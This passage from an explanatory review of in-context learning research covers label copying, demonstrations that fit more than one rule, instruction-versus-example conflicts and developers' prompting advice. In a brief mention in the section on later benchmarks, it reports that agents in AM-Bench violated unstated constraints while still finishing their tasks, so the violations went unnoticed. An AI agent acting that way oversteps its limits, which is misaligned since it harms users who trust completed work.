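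The figures for wrong labels are more informative. GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly with ordinary examples, so without copying it would often have matched a duplicate's correct label, but it would have matched a wrong label only when it made a mistake, about 16% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues wanted to build prompts from unlabelled text with random labels, where copying the examples' labels does the most harm. They made two changes to reduce copying. First, they found the sentences most similar to the test input and used their neighbours in the original text as examples, since these tend to share a subject with the input without being near-duplicates of it. Second, they labelled the examples "good" and "bad" but had the model choose between "great" and "terrible", so it could not repeat a label. With both changes, GPT-J's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 58.5%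 to 65.8%, compared with 61.0% without examples.

Copying can be easier to spot when answers don't have to come from a fixed list. In the examples "New York → 2" and "Lyon → 1", the number is the count of vowels in the name, so "Florida" should get 3. If a model answers 1 or 2 instead, it has given a wrong answer that appears in the examples, which Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) call a copying error in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*. In three small models, such errors made up most of the mistakes on tasks like forming plurals. The researchers found neurons that contributed to copying in the vowel task, and switching them off also improved results on other tasks. Some of the copying therefore seems to come from a general tendency of these models rather than from the particular examples.

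Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying and applying the rule give different answers. Each prompt defines four endings for invented words. In one case, "small" adds "-il", "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The examples show three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to complete "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". The measure is

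P(copy) = p(copied answer) / (p(copied answer) + p(correct answer))

where each p is the probability the model gives to that answer. A value of 0.5 means that the model has no preference between the two.

Six of the 17 models preferred the copied answer (a score of 0.70 or more), eight preferred the correct one (0.30 or less), and three were in between. Yang and colleagues say that size doesn't explain the grouping, since Pythia-12B scored 0.80 and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.09. But within the Qwen2.5 family, the preference for copying fell steadily with size, from 0.86 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.49 at 1.5 billion, 0.10 at 3 billion and 0.02 at 7 billion. The five Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, showed no such decline and all scored between 0.73 and 0.91.

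The amount of training may explain some of this difference. Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of training. Early on, the nearest example influenced the answer more than the word "many" in the question did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens of text, and accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion. Pythia's training used about 300 billion tokens, so it may have ended before this reversal. This is only a plausible guess, because the two families also differ in their training data.

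A single example can determine the answer of a model that copies. Deleting the nearest example made Pythia-2.8B switch from preferring the copied answer to preferring the correct one, even though the prompt now contained less information. The deletion hardly affected Qwen3-8B, which wrote the correct form for 93% of the prompts. Near-duplicates of likely inputs are therefore riskiest in prompts for small or older models, particularly when a slight difference between the example and the input changes the right answer.

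### When the author wants the model to copy

Many authors add examples because they want the model to copy something. A program that reads the answers needs them in a fixed format, and a company may want every letter to open and close the same way. By the definition used here, copying such features is not a bias. In the GSM8K tests, Qwen benefited from copying the marker because the script could not read the answer without it. Llama also benefited from copying the pattern of reasoning before answering.

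A prompt's author usually wants the model to copy some features of an example but not others, and the model sees them all together. Suppose a shop's customer service prompt includes three example replies, each of which is about 60 words long, opens with the customer's name and apologises for a delay. The shop wants the greeting in every reply, but it may not want the model to apologise to someone asking about opening hours or to answer a complicated refund question in 60 words. Adding more examples of the same kind would only make all three features look more deliberate. Examples that keep the greeting but vary in length, and apologise only when something has gone wrong, give the model better evidence of what the shop wants.

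Unwanted copying is harder to detect in letters than in mathematics, because letters have no answer key. The prompt's author can run the same test questions with and without the examples and compare features such as length, opening phrases and apologies. For tasks with a checkable answer, scoring should not depend on format, so that better formatting isn't mistaken for a better answer.

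## Correct examples that fit more than one rule

Suppose a prompt labels several enthusiastic film reviews "1" and several angry restaurant reviews "0". The labels could stand for praise and criticism, or for films and restaurants, and every example is correct either way. Such examples are underspecified, meaning that two or more rules explain them equally well. The prompt's author may not notice the ambiguity, which matters only when the rules give different labels, as they do for a glowing restaurant review. The model then tends to follow whichever rule it was already biased towards.

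### Which features GPT-3 preferred

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts like this on purpose. Each had 16 examples, eight per label, with "0" and "1" as labels and no instruction. A standard feature, such as sentiment, and a rival feature, such as the final punctuation mark, both predicted every label. If h₁(x) is the label under the standard rule and h₂(x) the label under the rival rule, then every example satisfied

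y = h₁(x) = h₂(x)

The two rules gave different labels for all 1,200 test items (h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)), so each answer matched exactly one rule. A model with no preference would match each rule 50% of the time, but so would a model that gave every item the same label. The researchers shuffled the examples and calibrated the label probabilities to limit majority-label and recency bias.

They tested a base version of GPT-3 and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. On reviews, both models followed sentiment at least 92% of the time when the examples also fit a rule based on length, punctuation, capitalised words or the presence of a particular word. The only strong alternative to sentiment was the source of the review (films or restaurants), which the base model followed 43.9% of the time and the tuned model 7.6%.

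The two models differed more on pairs of sentences. When the labels could depend on whether one sentence follows from the other or on the genre of the text, the base model used genre 88.5% of the time and the tuned model 34.1%. On comments that might be toxic, neither model used toxicity clearly more or less often than the alternative, such as the gender of the people mentioned.

### What changed the preference

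Si and colleagues then tried four separate ways to move the models towards the rival feature. They added an instruction that described the feature, used label words that named it (such as "short" and "long"), added a one-sentence reason to each example, or replaced half of the examples with ones on which the two rules disagree. The table shows the percentage of cases in which text-davinci-002 followed the rival feature instead of sentiment.

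| Rival feature | Original prompt | Instruction | Label words | Reasons | Separating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length | 1.4 | 18.9 | 72.3 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Capitalised words | 1.6 | 38.3 | 12.8 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | about 15 | 3.4 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

Three of the four methods switched the model almost completely from following sentiment to following the source of the review. None of them got it to follow punctuation more than half the time, and eight separating examples had almost no effect. The weak result for the length instruction may be partly due to its wording, which told the model to predict whether a review was longer than 40 words and then to answer "1" if it was shorter.

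Averaged over all tasks, separating examples worked best for the base model. They raised its use of the rival feature by 18.6 points, while instructions lowered it by 2.4. For the tuned model, separating examples raised it by 21.1 points, slightly less than instructions or label words did and well below the 33.8 points from reasons.

Si and colleagues suggest that some features, such as word overlap between two sentences, may be hard for models to recognise. That can't fully explain the punctuation results. The same kind of separating examples raised the base model's use of punctuation from 1.7% to 26.9%, and the tuned model is unlikely to be worse at detecting an exclamation mark. The tuned model probably just had a stronger preference for sentiment than the base model did.

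### How much one separating example is worth

Under the formula for inferring a hidden task, an example changes the odds between two rules only if it is more likely under one rule than the other. Typical examples are equally likely under both, so they can't resolve the ambiguity.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model favours rule A over rule B by 9 to 1. An example that fits both rules is equally probable under each, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many such examples the prompt contains. Now suppose the author adds a separating example whose label is 90% probable under B and 10% probable under A, because labels are occasionally wrong. That label is nine times more likely under B, so the odds become even. A second such example makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of B.

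By this calculation, eight separating examples would overcome any initial preference below about 43 million to 1 (9⁸). Text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment 98% of the time after eight such examples, so it must have started with an extreme preference or given each example much less weight than the calculation assumes. The examples may have shifted its odds without changing many answers, because an answer changes only when the odds pass 1 to 1.

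More recent evidence supports the basic prediction. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) tested two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion parameters, on two tasks that required the name of a sport or a person as the answer. The researchers drew examples either from an ambiguous pool, which several rules could explain, or from an identifying pool, which pointed more strongly to one rule. The prompt format, test questions and number of examples were the same for both pools. Identifying examples gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally widened with more examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) contains the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

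### Correct examples that lowered accuracy

Examples that separate the possible rules can cause their own problems if they replace the typical ones. The SST-2 experiment in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* used 32 film-review examples. Each example, and the final test sentence, came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis and output only "positive" or "negative", so the models were unlikely to mistake the task. The researchers reversed the sentiment of a growing share of the examples and updated the labels to match, so every example in every prompt was correct. For instance, changing "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" turns a positive example into a negative one.

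The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over 100 random draws on ordinary test sentences and on test sentences altered in the same way.

| Model | Test sentences | No examples | All ordinary | A quarter altered | Three quarters altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | ordinary | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama 2, 7B | altered | 93.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 71.0 | 88.7 |
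| Llama 3.1, 8B | ordinary | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | altered | 93.6 | 62.6 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | altered | 79.1 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 95.4 | 99.2 |

With all 32 examples altered, 12 of the 15 models tested did worse on ordinary sentences than with no examples, seven of them by more than five points. Llama 2 7B fell below its zero-shot score once half of the examples were altered. Larger models' scores mostly varied less, and the biggest recent models stayed within a point of their best score.

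As a control, the researchers replaced examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." With all 32 inputs replaced, Llama 2 7B scored 85.6% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.1%, and most other models hardly changed. Correct examples of the task hurt the two Llama models much more than irrelevant sentences did, so general disruption of the prompt can't explain their losses.

The researchers argue that a prompt full of negated sentences makes reversal look like part of the rule. When a negated sentence containing "wonderful" is labeled "negative", the example fits both "judge what the sentence means" and "give the opposite of what the words suggest". Ordinary examples are ambiguous in a different way, because they fit both "judge what the sentence means" and "go by words like 'wonderful' and ignore the rest".

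| Examples in the prompt | Judge the meaning | Go by the words | Reverse the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | fits | fits | does not fit |
| Altered only | fits | does not fit | fits |
| Both kinds | fits | does not fit | does not fit |

Only a mixture of ordinary and altered examples excludes both unwanted rules, and the accuracies are largely consistent with this. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 23 and 25 points higher on ordinary sentences when eight of the 32 examples were ordinary than when none were. Altering eight of 32 ordinary examples raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on altered sentences from 37.3% to 85.2% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary ones.

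Two of the smallest models, Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5-2B, don't fit this account, because they did even worse on altered sentences after seeing altered examples. Some models may also have copied the label of an example that closely resembled the test sentence. In a further test, altered examples that looked less like the originals hurt performance less, at least when there were few of them, as one would expect if models were copying.

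The researchers also tried milder changes to logic problems, adding distracting facts and shuffling the premises without changing the answers. On the hardest set, altering all eight examples lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still far above its zero-shot score of 56.5%.

The researchers added irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. They tested only Llama 2 models, with 16 examples. On the more complex problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger models held steady or improved slightly. The smallest model may have learned from the examples to leave out some of a problem's numbers, then left out ones it needed, but the researchers did not test this.

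### Correct examples and useful examples

These results depend on a distinction that is easy to overlook when checking a prompt. An example is correct if its answer is the right one for its input, which anyone can verify by looking at that example alone. Its usefulness is the difference it makes to the model's errors:

usefulness of an example = error rate without it − error rate with it

If a model gets 20% of cases wrong without an example and 15% wrong with it, the example's usefulness is 5 percentage points. A negative value means the model makes more errors with the example than without it.

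How useful an example is depends on the cases the model will face. Replacing all the ordinary examples with altered ones lowered Llama 2 7B's score by 43 points on ordinary sentences and raised it by 41 on altered ones. Someone who expects mostly plain reviews may therefore need different examples from someone who expects heavy sarcasm, even though the task and the correct labels are the same.

Whether an example makes a difference also depends on the other examples in the prompt. In the earlier illustration, three separating examples would bring the odds to 1 to 81. Removing any one of them leaves 1 to 9, so the answers stay the same and each example, tested by itself, appears useless. Removing all three would bring back the wrong rule. Anyone deleting examples that seem to make no difference should therefore test again after each deletion.

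### Links that arise by accident

Si and colleagues created their ambiguities deliberately, but a short prompt can easily contain them by chance. Suppose a prompt has eight examples, four for each label, and each text has a 50% chance of some irrelevant feature, such as mentioning a woman. The probability that this feature appears in every example of one label and none of the other is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. If the texts can vary in 100 independent features of this kind, the probability that at least one separates the labels perfectly is 1 − (127/128)¹⁰⁰, or about 54%. With 16 examples, eight for each label, it falls to about 0.3%.

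Adding examples removes most perfect matches between a feature and a label that arise by chance, but not links that come from how the author collected the examples. If all the complaints come from emails and all the praise from a web form, adding a hundred more of each from the same sources will leave that link in place. Imperfect links can also influence a model. Schoch and Ji found that small differences in length were enough.

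Accidental links matter most when the feature is something like gender or race. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the emotion in sentences about men and women. Without examples, OPT-6.7B recognised sadness in 52% of the sad sentences about women and 68% of those about men. With examples, it recognised sadness in 88% of those about women and 42% of those about men, and it labelled more than half of the sad sentences about men as fear.

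This is close to the worst result for that model. Across the random draws of examples, the widest gender gap in recognising any one emotion averaged 18 points and reached 47. Guo and colleagues' main finding is that examples can make the worst case worse, even when overall accuracy is high. They attribute this to spurious correlations between emotion and gender. However, they did not vary how often the examples paired each gender with each emotion, so the examples may have brought out a stereotype from training instead of introducing a new link. Most of the models were also several years old.

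Balancing the number of men and women in the examples reduced OPT-6.7B's widest gap from 47 to 33 points, but reduced its average gap only from 18 to 17. A balanced count is a weak safeguard because a prompt with two sad women and two happy men still links gender to emotion perfectly. To break that link, each gender has to appear with each emotion. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* reports more encouraging results with data in tables, where deliberately including examples from minority groups made predictions considerably fairer without lowering accuracy.

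### Choosing examples that separate rival rules

A prompt writer can list the features that happen to go with each label, then look for examples where they don't. In the review task, a review can be praise or criticism and can end in an exclamation mark or a full stop, which gives four combinations. Four examples, one from each combination, are in principle enough to show which feature determines the label, while sixteen examples from only two combinations can fit either rule.

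Covering every combination of features quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, but one example can rule out several rival rules at once. If the positive examples are all short film reviews with exclamation marks, and the negative ones are all long restaurant reviews with full stops, then a long, favourable restaurant review that ends in a full stop contradicts the rules based on length, source and punctuation. It is more useful than another typical positive review, which would contradict none of them. The SST-2 results suggest keeping some typical examples as well, so that the model doesn't treat the unusual ones as typical.

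Careful selection seems to help less when the prompt already contains a good definition. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) started with written definitions of 236 criteria, such as "incongruity and surprise mechanics", and added lists of texts that did or did not satisfy each criterion. None of the methods for choosing or writing examples did better than arbitrary examples with the same kind of label. One selection rule provided no examples for 131 of the criteria, so it had little chance to help. Still, a definition may already exclude most of the rival rules, leaving few for carefully chosen examples to rule out.

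Cases where the rules give different labels are also the ones to test. A model that labels reviews by their punctuation instead of their sentiment gets every typical review right, so a high score on typical reviews doesn't show which rule it is following. Testing it on a few favourable reviews that end in full stops, and a few hostile ones that end in exclamation marks, would show which.

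## Instructions and examples compared on the same task

A prompt can contain a rule, examples that follow it, or both. When researchers specify the same task each way, a model that follows instructions well usually identifies a simple rule faster from an instruction than from examples. Examples can still convey information that is hard to put into words. When the instruction and the examples conflict, some models almost always follow the instruction and others almost never do.

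### Sentences that fit two rules

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a set of tasks called AmbiBench, in which either an instruction or further examples can remove an ambiguity. The task is to label each sentence X or Y, and two features of the sentence could determine the label. "The duck is in the canyon", for instance, mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The six features form three pairs:

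- a human or animal subject, and an indoor or outdoor location
- a religious or secular leader, and the pronoun "he" or "she"
- a proper or common noun, and a negated or affirmative verb

In the first test, each prompt contained two labelled examples and a third sentence to label. One prompt labelled a hawk in a canyon X and a director in a museum Y, so the labels could follow either the subject or the location. The third sentence put a hiker in a meadow, where the two rules lead to different labels. An informative instruction named the feature that mattered, while an uninformative one had the words "category withheld" in its place. The researchers gave each model 720 prompts with each kind of instruction.

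With uninformative instructions, people and many of the models scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The exception was negation, where people got every answer right without being told the feature, perhaps because a "not" stands out. With informative instructions, people scored 100% on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, came close. All the other models did much worse, including the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 and smaller models trained with human feedback. Stating the rule was therefore enough only for models that were both large and trained with human feedback. The human scores are not very precise, because only 84 people took part and each answered one prompt, an average of seven answers per task and kind of instruction.

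The second test withheld the feature throughout and relied on examples. Models and people labelled 20 sentences in turn and saw the correct answer after each one. The two features now varied independently. The first answer leaves two possible rules, one for each feature, and every later sentence has an even chance of separating them. The probability that both rules still fit after n examples is

(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

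After five examples, the chance that the rule is still ambiguous is 1/16, so an ideal learner would know the rule about 94% of the time. All the models fell well short of this. The best, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 human participants, who did about as well as a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since people may have tired or lost concentration over 20 sentences.

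People did clearly better with instructions than with examples. They were almost perfect when a sentence named the relevant feature, but not when they had to work it out from examples that contained the same information. That sentence was easy to write because each rule concerned one simple feature, whereas a rule for good customer service would be much harder to write.

### Training on ambiguous prompts

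The success of text-davinci-002 with examples was surprising, since OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that its training data had included unclear instructions accompanied by examples. To test this, they fine-tuned the base GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. They did this three times with a different pair held out each time. The fine-tuned models caught up with text-davinci-002 and appeared to outperform it over the first eight examples.

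Control models did not improve when trained on the same kinds of sentences with only one feature varying in each prompt, so the gain came from practice at telling two rules apart rather than familiarity with the format. But all six tasks share the same simple structure, so the experiment doesn't show that such practice would help with ambiguous requests in general.

The models could not always state a rule they followed. After 20 examples, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 what the withheld category was. The models sometimes named religious leaders or proper nouns correctly, but they struggled with the other four features. A developer using these models, at least, could not rely on asking them which rule the examples had conveyed.

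Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more realistic task, in which text-davinci-002 wrote commands to create storage space on Amazon's cloud service. Both examples in the prompt had a customer with a Japanese name and a server region in Japan. For a customer called Margaret Richards, the model sometimes kept the region and sometimes chose one to match the name, and either choice was reasonable. It changed the region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example that paired a name of a given national origin with the Japanese region almost completely stopped these changes for other names of that origin. An instruction stating the region would have covered every name, but the prompt's writer would first have had to notice the problem, which is difficult when a command contains many settings.

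Later benchmarks use longer tasks and mostly concern gaps in the instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred parts of the specifications for 48 tasks and ran five models on them as agents, which can take actions such as running commands. The agents often failed to finish when part of the goal was missing or vague. Gaps in the constraints, such as a missing limit on what the agent could change, led to more violations, but the agents could still finish, so a user who checked only for completion would miss the violations. *Ambig-DS* (2026) contains 112 data-science tasks, each in a clear version and a version that is ambiguous about what to predict or how to measure success.

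### Function vectors from instructions and examples

A model may reach the same answer in different ways when given an instruction and when given a set of examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used function vectors to compare instructions with examples. A function vector is a pattern of internal activity that makes a model perform a task when researchers add it to the model's internal state. For example, adding the right vector can make a model answer "Egypt" with "Cairo" even though nothing in the prompt asks for a capital city.

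Earlier researchers had developed a way to extract these vectors from examples:

1. Give the model prompts with correct examples, such as countries and their capitals, and record the average output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from the first step, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer.
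4. Repeat this for every head, select the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

The measurement in the third step is

effect of a head = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer, without replacement)

Davidson and colleagues extracted a vector from instructions by replacing the examples with a short instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the shuffled examples with text that did not convey the task, including ordinary prose and instructions for other tasks. They did this for about 50 simple tasks, mainly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the best models, adding the instruction vector to a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

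Instructions and examples mostly selected different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, seven were the same in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. This is still far more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The models thus seem to use partly separate mechanisms for the two kinds of prompt.

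Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention rather than from instructions and examples supplying different information. The experiment combined vectors, not prompts, so it gives only indirect support for the common practice of using both instructions and examples in a prompt.

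Davidson and colleagues suggest that learning from examples is the more basic ability. Vectors from examples worked in both base and instruction-tuned models, whereas vectors from instructions were much more effective in tuned ones. The heads selected with instructions were also fairly useful for building a vector from examples, but heads selected with examples were less useful for building one from instructions. These findings come from small models and tasks with one-word answers. The researchers also left out a few classification tasks because a brief instruction did not convey the expected answer format, so the comparison omits cases in which examples have an obvious practical advantage.

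### When examples contradict the instruction

The formula for inferring a hidden task suggests what might happen in a conflict. If a prompt contains one instruction and n examples that break it, then

final odds = starting odds × weight of the instruction × (weight of one example)ⁿ

where the odds are those of the instructed rule against the pattern in the examples. The instruction counts once, while the examples accumulate. With invented numbers, suppose that the two rules start out equally likely and the instruction makes its own rule 1,000 times more likely than the rival. If each contrary example halves the odds, ten of them bring the odds back to about even. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* proves a related result for an instruction unlike those in a model's training data. Under its assumptions, informative examples eventually outweigh the effect of such an instruction, because that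 effect stays fixed as the examples accumulate.

Training can make a model follow instructions despite any realistic number of contrary examples, but models differ greatly. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested 13 models on conversations in which a user asks for a certain behaviour, such as replying in a particular language, but the assistant's earlier replies show a different one. The researchers wrote these replies in advance to serve as examples of ignoring the request. Across 16 instructions and up to 50 such turns, each model's average rate of following the instruction fell between 1% and 99%, with models at both extremes. Standard capability test results predicted these rates poorly, so a developer has to test the particular model.

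*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested conflicts with a system message, which should take priority over the rest of the conversation. The system message set rules for the format of replies, and an earlier exchange between the user and the assistant either followed or broke them. The table shows scores for following the system message, in percent.

| What conflicts with the system message | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Average |
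|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.8 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| Part of the earlier exchange | 78.1 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
| More of the earlier exchange | 73.2 | 35.9 | 59.5 |
| The user's current request | 28.6 | 6.3 | 17.7 |

A single earlier exchange lowered the average by up to 20 points. Part of this drop may come from the earlier user's instruction rather than the reply that demonstrates the wrong format. The models date from 2024, but the wide range that Camassa and Shiller found two years later suggests that the problem persists in some models.

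The wording and position of an instruction affected the results. When only the first exchange conflicted with the system message, stricter wording in the system message raised the average score across all 13 models tested from 41.0% to 55.4%. When the format rules came in the current user message instead, models scored 84.2% despite a conflicting earlier exchange. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training, which usually teaches a model to follow the user's most recent request. Adding a general statement that system messages take priority made little difference. Repeating a specific rule after the examples is therefore more promising than stating which part of the prompt takes priority.

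Text can conflict with an instruction even when nobody intended it as an example. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, then had it complete a sentence. In their illustration, the model had to read "letter" as "mouse" and complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word, such as "letter", from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word, such as "mouse", from 18% to 2%.

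Inserting a single ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", then switched the preference back to "mouse". The sentence doesn't strictly contradict the instruction, since two words can refer to the same animal. Repetition of "mouse" alone is also unlikely to explain the switch, because inserted sentences had almost no effect when there was no redefinition. A sentence that used "letter" in the new sense barely changed the instruction's effect. These results come from one model and an artificial task, but they show that a stray sentence can undo an instruction the model had been following.

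An agent's own mistakes can have a similar effect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a failed command still visible in their context. Adding an instruction did not reduce repetition across the whole set of tasks, although it led to more varied attempts on one of them. Recording the failure more abstractly did reduce repetition overall. Editing or removing an unwanted pattern already in the prompt may work better than telling the model to ignore it.

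Users can't count on a model to point out a conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find incompatible requirements in written instructions. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so with average F1 scores of 91.5% and 87.3%. But when models had to carry out such instructions, they rarely mentioned the conflict or asked which requirement to follow.

### What developers currently advise

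Anthropic tells Claude users to choose examples close to their actual use, and to vary them enough that the model doesn't pick up "unintended patterns". It recommends three to five examples, enclosed in tags to separate them from the instructions. An older version of the guide gave the same number but added that more examples meant better performance, especially on complex tasks. That is a poor general rule, given the evidence that models are sensitive to the order of examples and copy their style. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* is more cautious and urges developers to be vigilant with examples because the models attend closely to them.

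Google Cloud gives the firmest advice on combining the two, telling developers to always accompany examples with clear instructions. It warns that too few examples may have no effect and that too many can make a model overfit, or stick too closely to the cases shown. It also recommends consistent formatting across examples. Developers can follow both this and Anthropic's advice on variety by keeping the layout constant and varying the content. The template in Google Cloud's *Prompt design strategies* ends with a recap of the main constraints and output format, placed after the examples. This is consistent with the IHEval finding that models follow recent instructions more reliably.

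OpenAI's advice depends more on the kind of model. OpenAI's *Prompting* suggests putting the general tone or role in the system message and examples in a compact, easily updated block in user messages. In a guide that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI advised developers using its reasoning models to start without examples, add a few if the requirements are complex, and make sure the examples closely match the instructions. *Prompting o1*, an online course on one of these models, recommends one or two examples in place of a long explanation. The course's advice is compatible with OpenAI's if the developer tries a short instruction first and adds an example only when the result falls short.

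All three companies recommend examples for at least some tasks, but their guides mostly omit the tests behind this advice. A developer can treat figures such as three to five examples as a starting point. The right number also depends on whether the examples vary in the features that matter.

### The case for specifying by example

People can often recognise good work without being able to describe it. An editor who wants headlines that are dry but not sarcastic may know at once whether a headline qualifies, yet any written definition would leave much to interpretation. Five headlines the editor likes narrow down the meaning of "dry". Examples also show exactly where a heading, comma or blank line belongs, which can take several sentences to explain. One clear instruction may be enough for a simple format, as it was for the answer marker in school mathematics problems.

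*AmbigNLG* (2024) tested whether models could tell if a written instruction was ambiguous in particular ways. Eight similar labeled examples made all the open models more accurate and more balanced between "ambiguous" and "clear", but GPT-3.5 did not follow this trend. Examples should be useful for this task because categories of ambiguity are hard to define precisely.

The main objection is that examples also convey things the prompt's author did not choose. The five headlines may all be about politics, or all have six words. An experiment with people suggests that careful selection can answer much of this objection. In *Showing versus Doing*, participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles, either to do well or to show someone else how the tiles worked. Those who were teaching visited a greater variety of tiles and retraced their steps more often, an average of 1.38 times compared with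 0.10. Both groups earned about the same reward, but a learner could infer more from the teaching group's moves.

Many prompt authors copy their examples from ordinary past work. These examples show the task done well, but nobody chose them to rule out a wrong interpretation. The editor could instead choose headlines that vary in subject and length, and add a sarcastic one marked as unsuitable. Any accidental pattern the editor fails to notice would still remain.

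### The case for specifying by instruction

An instruction can name the relevant feature directly, which narrows the possibilities before the learner sees any examples. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) illustrates this with chess, whose rules a person can learn from an explanation but could hardly discover by trial and error. In a prompt, "label the sentiment, whatever the subject, length or punctuation" rules out three accidental patterns that a model might infer from the examples, even for combinations of features that no example contains.

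Prohibitions are particularly hard to convey by example. Four example replies without ellipses don't show that ellipses are forbidden, because the replies also lack semicolons, jokes and many other things. Anthropic's guide recommends stating both the rule and the reason for it, which here is that software will read the text aloud and can't pronounce an ellipsis. A model given the reason can also avoid other symbols the software can't pronounce, which the prompt's author may not have thought to list.

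Critics can reply that prompt writers do not know all their requirements in advance, and that models do not reliably follow stated requirements. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tested Qwen models with instructions that changed the usual goal of a familiar task. Small models could do the ordinary task but routinely ignored the change. Larger models generally did better, though not on every task. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that conflicts between instructions increased with the number of instructions. Most of these conflicts were not outright contradictions. For example, brevity and a full explanation may each be easy to provide alone but hard to combine.

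Models can also fail to follow examples. Eight examples that contradicted a rule based on sentiment hardly changed text-davinci-002's preference for sentiment over punctuation, so switching from instructions to examples does not guarantee that a model will adopt an unusual rule. Prompt writers can also discover missing requirements by reading a model's answers. They can add a sentence to the instructions for each mistake that matters, then check that it has not disrupted an older one. But this works only for requirements that they can eventually put into words. An editor who can say only that a headline "sounds wrong" has nothing to add to the instructions, and the most useful correction they can give is a better headline.

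Prompt writers who use both an instruction and examples can check for conflicts by running the same test inputs once with only the instruction and once with only the examples, then reading the cases where the answers differ. Some differences will show that the instruction is incomplete, such as when it doesn't specify a format. Others will show that the examples suggest a rule the writer never intended, and in these cases the combined prompt's output is hardest to predict.
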